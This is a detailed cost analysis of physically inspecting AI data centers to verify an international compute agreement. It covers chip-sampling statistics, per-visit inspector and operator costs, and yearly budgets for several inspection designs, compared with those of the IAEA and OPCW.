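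The idea of sampling chips comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on monitoring large training runs. In its scheme, AI chips keep logs of what they compute. An inspector reads the serial number of a selected chip, collects its logs and looks for tampering, either on site or at a neutral location. The visit described here leaves out the logs because current chips don't keep them in a form that inspectors could trust.

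Suppose a fraction f of the registered accelerators is irregular, meaning missing, swapped or altered. A check of one randomly chosen accelerator has a probability of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong, so the probability that n checks all find nothing is (1 − f)ⁿ. Inspectors who want a probability P of finding at least one irregular accelerator need enough checks to bring (1 − f)ⁿ down to 1 − P. Solving for n gives:

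**n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)**

If 1 percent of the accelerators are irregular, inspectors need 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one (2.996 ÷ 0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up).

| Irregular share | 90% chance of detection | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At ten minutes each, 299 checks take about 50 hours, or six inspector-days, and 2,995 checks take 62 inspector-days. Raising certainty from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more checks. Looking for a share one-tenth as large takes ten times as many.

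The size of the campus hardly affects the number of checks if the share of irregular accelerators stays the same. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one irregular accelerator when 1 percent are irregular, inspectors need exactly 258 checks at a site with 1,000 accelerators, 298 at one with 100,000 and 299 at one with a million. The formula slightly overstates the number of checks because it allows for checking the same accelerator twice, which inspectors never do.

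But an agreement may require inspectors to detect a fixed number of missing chips rather than a fixed share. One thousand missing chips are 1 percent of the total at this campus but 0.1 percent at a campus ten times as large, where finding them would take ten times as many checks. Shavit bases the sample size on the number of chips a forbidden training run would need, so the sample grows with the total stock of chips. Baker used a similar formula for a hypothetical world stock of 2.5 billion AI chips. If a violation used 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, a 90 percent chance of detection would require 58,000 to 580,000 checks annually. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 1,200 to 12,000 inspector-days.

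### Whether 1 percent is strict enough

One percent of this campus is 1,000 accelerators, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs that use more computing than 16 H100s can do in about two years. If the work divided perfectly among the chips, 2,800 H100-equivalents could do that much in about four days, and 0.1 percent of the campus could do it in about six weeks. A sample designed to catch a 1 percent diversion is therefore too small to enforce the draft by itself. It is easier to defend as a backup to the cameras, since an operator would have to get the equivalent of 14 full racks past them.

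Inspectors can do fewer checks per visit if the detection standard applies to a whole country rather than to each campus. Suppose a country has 20 campuses of this size and the aim is to detect irregularities in 1 percent of all its accelerators. Fifteen checks at each campus make 300 in total. If all the irregular chips were at one campus, they would be a fifth of the accelerators there, and 15 checks would find at least one with a probability of about 96 percent. Checking the sample would take two and a half hours per visit instead of 50. This works only if inspectors visit all 20 campuses and nobody can move chips between them until the visits are finished.

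Some discrepancies will be honest mistakes. If careless record-keeping has left 0.5 percent of the registry out of date, a sample of 299 will contain one or two discrepancies on average, even at a site that isn't cheating. Inspectors need time to trace each one, and the agreement needs to specify how many are acceptable.

### What a ten-minute check includes

The ten minutes include two for walking to the rack, four for a technician to open the server, two for reading the identification number and two for checking for tampering. All four figures are guesses, and liquid-cooled servers may take much longer to open. Stopping a server also interrupts the operator's work, which is a separate cost.

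Shavit guessed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At ten minutes a check, 1,000 chips take 21 inspector-days, which fits within the average of about 35 days that IAEA and OPCW inspectors spend at sites each year.

A printed serial number is weak evidence against a government determined to cheat, because someone could copy it onto another chip. Scher and Thiergart would prefer an identity tied to a secret key inside the chip. Some accelerators, including the H100, already have such a key, but it is unclear whether it would withstand an attack by a state with physical access to the hardware. Until that is known, inspectors would have to compare the chip's electronic identity with its label and appearance, and ten minutes may not be enough.

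### Checking whole racks

A technician who has opened a rack could check all 72 accelerators in it. Five racks would supply 360 checks, more than the 299 required, with far less walking. If the irregular accelerators are scattered at random across the campus, the chance of finding at least one is about 97 percent.

A cheater would be more likely to remove or replace whole racks. If 14 of the 1,390 racks are irregular, five randomly chosen racks have only a 5 percent chance of including an irregular one. Inspectors would need to open 267 racks for a 95 percent chance. Checking every accelerator in those racks would take about 400 inspector-days, but checking one per rack is enough to expose a rack that someone has replaced entirely. The better plan is therefore to spread the 299 checks over as many racks as possible, which also works when the irregular chips are scattered.

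### The first visit

Inspectors would record a baseline on the first visit and check for changes on later ones. Checking all 100,000 accelerators individually would take 2,083 inspector-days, nearly as many as the OPCW spent on all its industry inspections in 2024. A faster method would start from the operator's inventory and the manufacturer's shipping records. Inspectors would then read the identification numbers electronically, one rack at a time, and open a random sample of servers to confirm that the readings are genuine.

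| Task on the first visit | Inspector-days | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plans | 10 | Two inspectors for five days |
| Electronic reading of every rack | 29 | Ten minutes per rack |
| Physical sample | 10 | 459 checks, for a 99% chance of detecting a 1% share |
| Installing cameras | 30 | 60 cameras, two people for two hours each |
| Installing power meters and data link | 10 | Two people for five days |
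| Records and rules for access | 10 | Two inspectors for five days |
| Meetings and report | 10 | One day for each of ten inspectors |
| **Total** | **109** | |

Ten inspectors could finish in 11 days. Checking the full inventory of a large nuclear facility can similarly occupy up to 10 inspectors for 7 to 14 days, according to an IAEA publication that Baker quotes. At $4,000 per inspector-day, the first visit would cost about $490,000, including travel from a regional office but not the purchase of equipment.

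Inspectors could avoid much of this work at a campus still under construction by mounting cameras before the racks arrive and recording each rack at delivery. If the operator later adds a hall, inspectors would need to make a smaller baseline visit for that hall.

### Equipment for one site

The prices in this table are assumptions. Yearly cost means the purchase price divided by the service life, plus upkeep.

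| Item | Number | Price each | Service life | Yearly upkeep | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident cameras, installed | 60 | $15,000 | 6 years | 10% of price | $240,000 |
| Secure data link | 1 | $100,000 | 5 years | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Power meters, installed | 12 | $10,000 | 10 years | 10% of price | $24,000 |
| Seals | 300 | $50 | 1 year | None | $15,000 |
| **Total** | | | | | **$339,000** |

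The purchases cost about $1.1 million. Fifty of the cameras cover the aisles, which hold about 28 racks each, and ten cover gates and loading doors. The seals go on storerooms, unused power connections and the camera housings, all of which staff open far less often than the racks.

The camera price is the most important of these and the least certain. If the IAEA spent its whole 2026 budget for providing and servicing instruments on the 1,376 cameras it had in 2023, each would cost about €16,000 a year. That is an upper limit, because the same budget also pays for seals and radiation detectors. The assumed $4,000 per camera per year is about a quarter of that limit. At the upper limit, 60 cameras would cost about $1 million a year.

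A host might refuse the data link. Baker notes that nuclear inspectorates have accepted cameras that don't send live pictures off site. Without the link, inspectors would collect the recordings on their next visit. This would save the $60,000, but nobody would see a removal until months later.

Each inspector brings a scanner, a secure laptop and a device for reading chip identities. This kit might cost $20,000 and last four years, with annual upkeep of 10 percent of the purchase price. If each inspector uses the kit on ten visits a year, it adds $700 per inspector to the cost of each visit.

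These prices leave out network taps and other devices that would show what the chips are calculating. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress, so any price for them now would be a guess.

### Travel from a central or a regional office

The comparison below is for a campus in the United States, where most of the large sites are. The fares and daily rates are assumptions.

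| Per inspector, four days on site | Central office in Europe | Regional office in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Return fare | $2,500 | $600 |
| Hotel and meals at $300 a night | $1,800 | $1,500 |
| Local transport | $200 | $200 |
| **Total** | **$4,500** | **$2,300** |
| **Team of six** | **$27,000** | **$13,800** |

The regional office saves $13,200 in travel per visit, as well as working time. If each inspector from Europe spends two more working days on flights and rest, the team loses 12 days, worth about $11,000 for staff who each cost $200,000 a year. The table leaves out this loss because it is already part of the cost of an inspector-day.

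### Low, middle and high totals

The cost of an inspector-day again assumes $200,000 a year in pay and benefits. Inspectors spend 80 days a year at sites in the low case, 50 in the middle case and 35 in the high case. OPCW inspectors average 35 days, and IAEA inspectors probably do too, so even the middle case assumes that an AI inspectorate would get more site days from each inspector than either agency does.

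| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular share to detect, with 95% probability | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Accelerators checked | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Minutes per check | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Team and stay | 4 for 2 days | 6 for 4 days | 12 for 9 days |
| **Inspector-days** | **8** | **24** | **108** |
| Cost of one inspector-day | $2,500 | $4,000 | $5,700 |
| Labor | $20,000 | $96,000 | $616,000 |
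| Travel | $7,000 | $14,000 | $72,000 |
| Test tools | $3,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| **Cost per visit** | **$30,000** | **$114,000** | **$696,000** |
| Equipment left at the site, per year | $135,000 | $339,000 | $1 million |

In the low case, inspectors spend 15 seconds on each rack, use 15 cameras to watch the gates and doors, and use no power meters. In the high case, they spend a minute on each rack, post someone at every building during the count, and spend three times as long on the records. Inspectors work from a regional office in the low and middle cases and from the central office in the high case.

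The cost per visit leaves out planning, analysis and other headquarters costs, so it is closer to a marginal cost than an average cost. At the IAEA's full cost of about €17,000 per inspector-day, the middle visit would cost about $440,000.

The irregular share matters most. Lowering it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent in the middle case adds 56 inspector-days and about $225,000 in labor. If inspectors spend 35 days a year at sites instead of 50, the visit costs $41,000 more. Doubling the time per check adds $25,000 when the sample is 299, but $250,000 when it is 2,995. Using the central office adds $13,000 in travel. The equipment cost depends almost entirely on the number of cameras and their price. For a site visited only once a year, the equipment would cost about three times as much as the visit.

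## What an inspection costs the data center's operator

A well-planned visit to the example campus would cost the operator about $280,000, roughly two and a half times what the inspectorate spends on it. If the visit is badly planned, it could cost the operator more than $12 million, because opening a few servers at the wrong moment can stop a training run on all 100,000 accelerators. The operator also pays for staff time and for protecting secrets, and takes on a security risk by letting visitors in.

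### Staff time

The closest precedent is the missile plant at Magna, where the United States needed 50 to 60 people per rotation to host Soviet inspectors. If the Soviets posted about 30 inspectors there, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, hosting each inspector took about two people.

At that ratio, six inspectors on a four-day visit need 12 hosts, who would spend a total of 48 person-days on it. The hosts would include escorts, technicians to open the servers, a lawyer and government officials. Updating the inventory and preparing the halls might take another 24 person-days, and reviewing the inspectors' report might take eight. At $1,000 per person-day, all 80 person-days would cost $80,000.

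Chemical companies probably spend much less per visit. The OPCW's average inspection of an ordinary chemical plant takes 8.3 inspector-days. If a company assigned two hosts to each inspector, they would spend about 17 person-days on the visit, plus preparation. Companies also have to prepare yearly declarations, whether or not inspectors come. A data center operator would likewise have to keep its chip registry current between visits.

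### The price of an accelerator-hour

An operator that takes an accelerator out of service loses the revenue it could have earned, and the rental price is the simplest measure of that loss. The campus's accelerators are roughly as fast as Nvidia's B200 and B300, which rented for $9.52 and $10.85 an hour on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The cloud company Nebius has charged $8.50 and $9.50 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The estimates below use $10 an hour.

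That may be too high. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a B200 at $3.68, apparently for April 2026, though prices have risen since. Advertised prices also tend to exceed what customers pay. In October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table therefore includes $3.68 as a low case.

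The operator saves only about 21 cents an hour in electricity for each accelerator that is off, at the campus's average of 2.65 kilowatts per accelerator and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| What the operator takes out of service | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost at $3.68 | Cost at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each server with a sampled accelerator, for one hour | 1,196 | $4,400 | $12,000 |
| Each rack with a sampled accelerator, for two hours | 43,056 | $158,000 | $431,000 |
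| The whole campus, for one day | 2.4 million | $8.8 million | $24 million |

The table is based on an assumed sample of 299 accelerators, each in a different rack, with four accelerators per server. The hours out of service are also assumed, and include time to restart and test the machines.

Shutting down whole racks is expensive because 299 racks hold more than a fifth of the campus's accelerators. Checking every accelerator in five racks would cost the operator only $7,200, but would probably miss the replacement of a few whole racks.

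Halting the campus for a day would cost the operator about 200 times what the inspectorate spends on the visit, but none of the inspectors' tasks described earlier requires such a halt.

### Why a few servers can stop a training run

The two smaller losses in the table are realistic only if the other accelerators keep working. In a large training run, those accelerators may have to stop.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens at Meta. Training proceeds in steps of about 20 seconds. In each step, every accelerator processes its share of the data, and then all of them combine their results to update the model. None can start the next step until all have contributed, so if one server drops out, the whole run stops while software finds a replacement, reconnects the accelerators and loads the last saved copy of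 the run. With 98,000 accelerators, reconnecting takes about 200 seconds, and the whole recovery takes up to ten minutes.

Stopping 100,000 accelerators for ten minutes costs $167,000. In the example visit, four inspectors work in parallel and together finish a check every two and a half minutes on average. If each check interrupted the run, the run could not recover until the inspectors had finished the whole sample, and the operator would lose 12.5 hours of computing, worth $12.5 million.

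A campus used mostly to answer users' queries would avoid this loss, since its operator can send the queries to other servers. On a campus with several smaller training runs, each check interrupts only one of them.

### Spare servers, checkpoints and maintenance

Operators already deal with servers dropping out. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run with 100,000 accelerators suffers a failure every 18 minutes. If each recovery takes ten minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, go to useful training. Their solution is to divide the accelerators into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a server fails, its group drops out and the others continue. This cuts the stoppage to three minutes and raises useful training time to 80 percent.

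An operator can prepare for an inspection better than for a failure. Its software could replace all 299 selected servers in the run with spares in a single restart, which would cost $167,000. Nobody has to touch the selected servers, so inspectors can keep them in view until the check. After the check, they become the new spares.

This plan requires spares equal to 1.2 percent of the campus. An operator that expects 80 failures a day needs a large reserve anyway. With only a quarter as many spares, it could swap the servers in four batches, and the four restarts would cost $667,000.

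The restarts could also cost almost nothing if the operator swapped out servers for inspection only when a failure had already stopped the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok's owner delays some software changes in this way. With a failure every 18 minutes, the run would restart about 42 times during the 12.5 hours of sampling, so the operator would have to swap only seven or eight servers each time.

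Saved copies of a training run, called checkpoints, limit how much work an unexpected stop destroys. If the operator saves one every 30 minutes, a stop destroys 15 minutes of work on average, worth $250,000 on this campus. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every training step while slowing training by less than 0.9 percent.

Engineers also stop training on purpose to change code or data. These manual restarts made up 17.3 percent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months. Even with such interruptions, one three-month job on 9,600 accelerators spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive training, and a single planned restart for inspectors would hardly change that share.

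Visits during scheduled maintenance would interrupt even less work, but an operator that chose the date could hide violations beforehand. The operator could instead announce several maintenance periods, and the inspectorate could pick one at random and give only the usual notice. Inspecting only servers already out for repair would not work, because the operator decides which servers those are.

### Why a delay costs less than an interruption

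Using a financial model, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late would cost $543 million, or about $1.5 million a day. If their 100 megawatts means IT power, a delay at the example campus would cost $3.9 million a day at the same rate per megawatt. A one-day halt costs far more, $24 million if every accelerator is busy or $16.8 million at the 70 percent use that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assume.

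When a data center opens late, its owner earns revenue later but also buys the chips later, so the loss is roughly the return the owner could have earned on the site's value during the wait. In the model, the site is worth about $10 billion over its life and the discount rate is about 6 percent. A one-year wait therefore reduces the value by $10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06), or $566 million, which is close to the model's result.

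When a working site halts, its owner permanently loses the day's revenue, while the chips it has already paid for keep losing value as newer ones appear. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate the 100-megawatt site's revenue at nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At the scale of the example campus, that is about $17 million a day. This is close to the $16.8 million figure, but the agreement only checks the arithmetic, because both figures assume $10 an hour and 70 percent use.

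The delay figure applies if an inspectorate holds up construction, for example while it approves camera positions. Each week of delay would cost the example campus about $28 million. If finished racks stand idle until inspectors count them, the loss is closer to the loss from an interruption. Inspectors can avoid this by recording each rack when it arrives.

### Trade secrets and managed access

Concern about trade secrets has already helped to block one inspection system. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. Belfield recounts that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against creating one in the 1990s to protect its trade secrets.

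An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and strategy, gives other reasons for the failure, including disputes over biodefense and export controls. It also cites the technology itself, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector may therefore have to learn a lot about legitimate work to rule out weapons work.

Data center operators could make the same objection to inspectors who check what the accelerators are calculating, since those checks may require access to code, network traffic or usage records. The objection is much weaker against a chip count, which requires only each chip's identity and location. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, yet the OPCW inspects their plants under managed access. Commercial secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse chip counts altogether, though it is a good reason to limit what inspectors see.

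Even a limited inspection can reveal something useful to a rival. The War on the Rocks article warns that data on chip availability and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and information on power use and hiring, these data might expose a laboratory's development schedule. Better AI could later extract more from the stored records. The article proposes letting hosts check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

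Nobody has timed managed access in an AI data center. If staff spend five minutes per rack covering the network cabling and uncovering it afterwards, 1,390 racks would take 116 hours of work and cost the host about $15,000. If a dispute over what to cover took a day to negotiate, it would cost the host another $12,000 for its 12 employees and the inspectorate about $26,000 for its team of six. The two sides can avoid repeating the dispute by agreeing on the rules at the first visit.

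Sensitive sites may need the stricter limits on foreign inspectors that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. Scher and Thiergart propose aiming the inspectors' cameras at the chips, which would keep most of the operator's staff and screens out of the recordings. They think the existing perimeter fences and cameras are probably good enough if both sides can monitor them, so the host might not have to build much there.

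### Several companies in one hall

Managed access is harder when several companies rent space in the same hall. The landlord can let inspectors into the building but may have no right to open a tenant's cage, the locked enclosure around its racks. A tenant with no AI accelerators might also object to foreign inspectors walking past its equipment. If five tenants each sent one employee to watch for four days, they would spend another $20,000 in total.

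Skipping the other tenants' cages would cost less, but an operator could then hide accelerators there. Inspectors could check these cages without touching a tenant's machines, either by looking in from the door or by reading the cage's power meter, since racks full of accelerators draw far more power than ordinary servers. The registry could also identify tenants by code numbers, so that inspectors don't learn which company rents which chips.

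Cloud customers may share the same servers, so a cage cannot separate them. Before an inspection, the operator would have to move customers' work off the selected servers and make sure no data remained on them. Rental contracts would need to allow this, or the operator might owe compensation for the interruption.

### Visitors as a security risk

Some inspectors may work for a foreign intelligence service. They could photograph equipment, plant a listening device or learn where a saboteur could do the most damage. The research organization RAND defines five security levels. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but foreign states are harder to stop. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached that level.

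Concern about spying can limit the inspections that countries agree to. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Inspections would have reassured each side but also given it a chance to spy. The two countries did not settle the number or their other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

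A data center operator can reduce the risk by keeping visitors' phones and laptops outside and examining the instruments they bring, or by storing a set of instruments on site, sealed by both sides. At an assumed ten person-days per visit, this costs $10,000. The remaining risk could cost far more. If the theft of a model would cost its owner $1 billion and a visit raised the chance of theft by one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $100,000 per visit. At one in 1,000, it would be $1 million. The $1 billion and the probabilities are guesses, so the total below excludes this loss.

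### The host's bill for one visit

| Cost | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $80,000 | Two hosts per inspector borrowed from Magna; the rest assumed |
| Sampled servers out of service | $12,000 | Current rental prices; one hour each assumed |
| One restart of a campus-wide training run | $167,000 | Meta's recovery time; current rental prices |
| Covers for network cabling | $15,000 | Assumed |
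| Screening visitors and instruments | $10,000 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$284,000** | |

An inspection costs the operator $284,000, which the campus earns in about 24 minutes at $10 an hour and 70 percent use. If the operator swaps servers only when failures have already stopped the run, the cost falls to $117,000, almost the same as the inspectorate's $114,000.

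## The yearly bill for today's data centers under three inspection designs

Visiting every large AI data center in the world two to four times a year would cost an inspectorate about $250 million a year, a third more than the IAEA spends on nuclear verification. Randomly checking 5 percent of the sites would cost about $21 million, and stationing inspectors permanently at every site would cost about $630 million. "Large" here means above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the middle estimate is that about 430 sites are that large.

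### Inputs

About 70 of the 430 sites are above 100 megawatts. The estimate assumes that a visit to each takes 24 inspector-days, as at the example campus. It assumes that the other 360 average 30 megawatts, enough for about 11,000 accelerators in 160 racks in one building. Counting those racks takes little more than an hour, but checking the sample of 299 accelerators still takes 50 hours, because a smaller site needs almost as large a sample. With shorter meetings and fewer records to read, a visit takes about 94 hours of work, which four inspectors can do in three days, or 12 inspector-days.

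| Input | Sites above 100 MW | Smaller sites | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites, middle count | 70 | 360 | Epoch AI's list plus assumed unlisted sites |
| Inspector-days per visit | 24 | 12 | Assumed task times |
| Cost per visit | $114,000 | $59,000 | Assumed pay, fares and tools |
| Equipment at the site, per year | $339,000 | $107,000 | Assumed prices; 60 cameras or 10 |
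| Regular visits per year | 4 | 2 | Average of 2.3 borrowed from the IAEA |
| Resident inspectors | 6 | 2 | Borrowed from the NRC |
| Yearly cost of residents | $3 million | $1 million | NRC hourly rate |

Six residents keep one post filled day and night, while two cover only the daytime.

The estimate bases headquarters costs on the IAEA's 2026 budget. For every euro the agency spends on its inspection divisions and instruments, it spends another 83 cents on the rest of its verification work, and the estimate adds the same proportion. Even a very small inspectorate would need lawyers, analysts and a secure registry, so the estimate assumes that headquarters costs at least $20 million, enough for 80 employees at $200,000 each plus offices and computers. It adds no separate headquarters costs for permanent presence, because the NRC's hourly rate already includes support.

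### Totals for the three designs

| Declared sites | Random checks of 5% of sites | Regular visits to every site | Permanent presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 175 | 135 inspector-days; 6 inspectors; $21 million | 7,800 inspector-days; 156 inspectors; $124 million | 102,000 inspector-days; 550 inspectors; $305 million |
| Middle: 430 | 300 inspector-days; 6 inspectors; $21 million | 15,360 inspector-days; 307 inspectors; $250 million | 211,000 inspector-days; 1,140 inspectors; $632 million |
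| High: 750 | 504 inspector-days; 10 inspectors; $22 million | 24,480 inspector-days; 490 inspectors; $403 million | 344,000 inspector-days; 1,860 inspectors; $1.03 billion |

The low count includes 50 sites above 100 megawatts, and the high count includes 90. A traveling inspector spends 50 days a year at sites, and a resident inspector spends 185. Random checks need at least six inspectors because one large campus requires a team of six.

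The $250 million for regular visits at 430 sites breaks down as follows:

- **Visits to the larger sites:** 70 × 4 × $114,000 = $31.9 million
- **Visits to the smaller sites:** 360 × 2 × $59,000 = $42.5 million
- **Equipment:** (70 × $339,000) + (360 × $107,000) = $62.3 million
- **Headquarters:** 0.83 × $136.7 million = $113.4 million

The 280 visits to larger sites take 6,720 inspector-days and the 720 visits to smaller ones take 8,640. At 50 inspector-days per inspector per year, this work requires 307 inspectors. If total staff were three times the number of inspectors, as at the IAEA, the inspectorate would employ about 920 people. Keeping inspectors permanently on site would take about 2,300 people, assuming one support employee per resident inspector.

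Headquarters accounts for almost the whole cost of random checks. The 21 or 22 visits in the middle row cost only $1.5 million. If inspectors instead visited all 430 sites once a year, without leaving cameras behind, the total would be about $54 million. Raising the coverage rate from 5 to 100 percent adds only about $32 million, so a 5 percent rate would be hard to justify on cost alone.

Inspecting fewer sites would save much more than visiting each one less often. Belfield recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. Regular visits to just the 70 sites above 100 megawatts would cost about $102 million.

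### Compared with the nuclear and chemical budgets

At the 2023 exchange rate, the IAEA's 2026 verification budget is about $185 million and the OPCW's is about $36 million. Random checks would cost a little over half as much as the OPCW's verification work and involve about a tenth as many visits as the OPCW makes to industry sites. Permanent presence would cost more than three times the IAEA's verification budget.

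With regular visits, the AI inspectorate would make fewer trips than the IAEA but spend far more time on each. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), and each took about three inspector-days on average. The AI inspectorate would make 1,000 visits averaging 15 inspector-days. It would also have 7,800 cameras, compared with the nearly 1,400 the IAEA maintained. The headquarters estimate is too low unless software reviews most of the recordings.

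At the IAEA's full cost of about $18,000 per inspector-day, 15,360 inspector-days would cost about $280 million. At the OPCW's cost of about $9,800, they would cost $151 million. The $250 million estimate falls between these figures, but it is not independent of the IAEA's because it uses the agency's ratio of headquarters costs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as usable now but labor-intensive, hard to expand and unable to provide continuous monitoring. At today's number of sites, the labor required is not prohibitive, since 307 inspectors is close to the number the IAEA employs. Continuous monitoring by people would require almost four times as many.

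These totals exclude the hosts' costs. Regular visits would cost hosts about $137 million a year, assuming $284,000 per visit at the larger sites and $80,000 at the smaller ones. Permanent presence would cost them about $420 million if two employees at $1,000 a day accompanied each resident inspector, as at Magna.

### Compared with data center investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A count after the first quarter put their plans at $725 billion. By July the total had reached $745 billion, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a range of $720 billion to $740 billion as of October, slightly lower because Microsoft cut its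 plan by $5 billion when outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Adding SpaceX, which includes xAI, raises the upper figure to $828 billion.

Regular visits would cost about 34 cents for every $1,000 of the $740 billion invested, and a permanent presence would cost 85 cents. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spent the cost of a year's regular visits in under three hours.

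The comparison somewhat understates the relative cost of inspection, because the companies also invest in things other than AI data centers. But even if only half of the money went to AI data centers, regular visits would cost less than 0.1 percent of that half. The investment total also leaves out data centers in other countries and those owned by other companies, which makes the relative cost of inspection look higher.

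The low percentage shows that the industry could pay for inspections, but not that anyone would agree to pay for them. Companies expect a return on their buildings, while inspection brings them no revenue, and governments would have to pay from budgets much smaller than $740 billion. The IAEA's and OPCW's budgets are better guides to what states have been willing to pay.

### How much inspectors' pay matters

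The IAEA and OPCW pay up to $130,000 a year, which comes to roughly the assumed $200,000 per inspector if benefits and allowances add about half. Senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that existing inspectorates recruit from fields with few well-paid private-sector jobs, while an AI inspectorate would compete with AI companies for many of the same people.

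The number of inspectors who need those skills depends on what the agreement limits. The example visit needs only technicians and someone trained in auditing to compare delivery records with the registry. An agreement that limited only the number and location of chips would need a few engineers at headquarters to design the tests and investigate odd results.

If inspectors also had to check network settings or training code, each team might need one engineer. The 1,000 regular visits would then occupy about 66 engineers. At $500,000 each, they would add $20 million and raise the total to $270 million. At $3 million each, they would raise it to about $434 million.

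Paying each of the 307 inspectors $500,000 would bring the total to $342 million, and paying each $3 million would bring it to about $1.1 billion. But reading serial numbers doesn't require a senior engineer. High engineering pay would be a bigger problem for permanent presence, which would cost more than $900 million if every resident earned $500,000. It would be cheaper to station technicians at the sites and send engineers only when a training run needed review.

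It may be harder to find 66 people who have current knowledge of large training systems and whom both the United States and China would trust. Many would have worked for the companies they inspected. A cooling-off period before they could inspect a former employer would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also reduce the number of candidates.

### Inspector-days, cameras and headquarters

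Pay is better supported than at least one other input. The table below changes one input at a time for regular visits at 430 sites. Headquarters costs grow with the number of inspectors but not with camera prices or engineers' pay.

| Change | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| None | $250 million |
| Headquarters costs half as much | $193 million |
| Inspectors look for 5% irregular accelerators instead of 1% | $213 million |
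| One engineer at $500,000 on every team | $270 million |
| Inspectors spend 35 days a year at sites instead of 50 | $298 million |
| Headquarters includes a share of agency-wide administration | $320 million |
| Each camera costs as much as the IAEA's upper limit | $355 million |
| Inspectors look for 0.1% irregular accelerators | $660 million |

The share of irregular accelerators that inspectors must be able to detect has by far the largest effect. Requiring them to detect a share of 0.1 percent adds about 56 inspector-days to each visit and raises the number of inspectors needed to more than 1,400. Regular visits would then cost slightly more than keeping inspectors on site permanently. Two resident inspectors at a smaller site provide 370 inspector-days a year, enough to check almost 3,000 accelerators several times over. If negotiators want such a strict standard, they should probably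 station inspectors at the sites instead of sending large teams back and forth.

Headquarters overhead is uncertain because agencies differ in which costs they count as verification and which as administration. IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €94.6 million for policy, management and administration, outside the verification budget. If half of that money were counted as verification spending, in line with verification's share of the agency's other spending, verification would cost about 28 percent more than its budget shows. An AI inspectorate inside an existing agency could share some of these services, while an independent one would have to pay for all of them.

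A permanent staff also creates costs that may not appear in an annual budget. At the end of 2023, the IAEA owed €409 million in future health insurance for former officials and had set no money aside for it. That is nearly as much as the agency's operational budget for 2026. A new inspectorate would not face such a debt for decades, but it would start accumulating one with its first hires unless it set money aside.

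The travel estimate, by contrast, is unlikely to make the total badly wrong. Travel makes up about 4 percent of the $250 million, the same share as in the IAEA's operational budget. Doubling it would add less to the total than adding one engineer to each team.

Two other features of an AI agreement could raise headquarters costs. AI changes on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so an inspectorate would have to keep rewriting its procedures and retraining its staff. They also found that under two-party treaties, states inspect each other directly 95 percent of the time. If the United States and China each ran their own inspectorate, the number of visits might stay the same, but both countries would need analysts, lawyers and training. The duplication would cost between the assumed minimum of $20 million and the full $113 million.

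Andersson Sundén and colleagues would prefer a new international body. Their plan would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud services, with routine visits only to the largest facilities and other visits when the data looked suspicious. This would mean fewer visits and shift money to data analysis at headquarters. The estimate of $102 million for regular visits to the 70 largest sites covers only the visiting part of that plan.

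### The first two years

Before starting routine visits, a new inspectorate would have to hire and train people and make a baseline visit to each site. A baseline visit takes 109 inspector-days at a site like the example campus and about 36 at a smaller one. Together, the 430 baseline visits take 20,590 inspector-days, a third more than a normal year of routine visits.

If training lasts six months and all 307 inspectors start on the same day, they could provide about 7,700 inspector-days in the second half of the first year, just enough for the 70 largest sites. The other 360 would take ten more months, so regular visits would start after 22 months.

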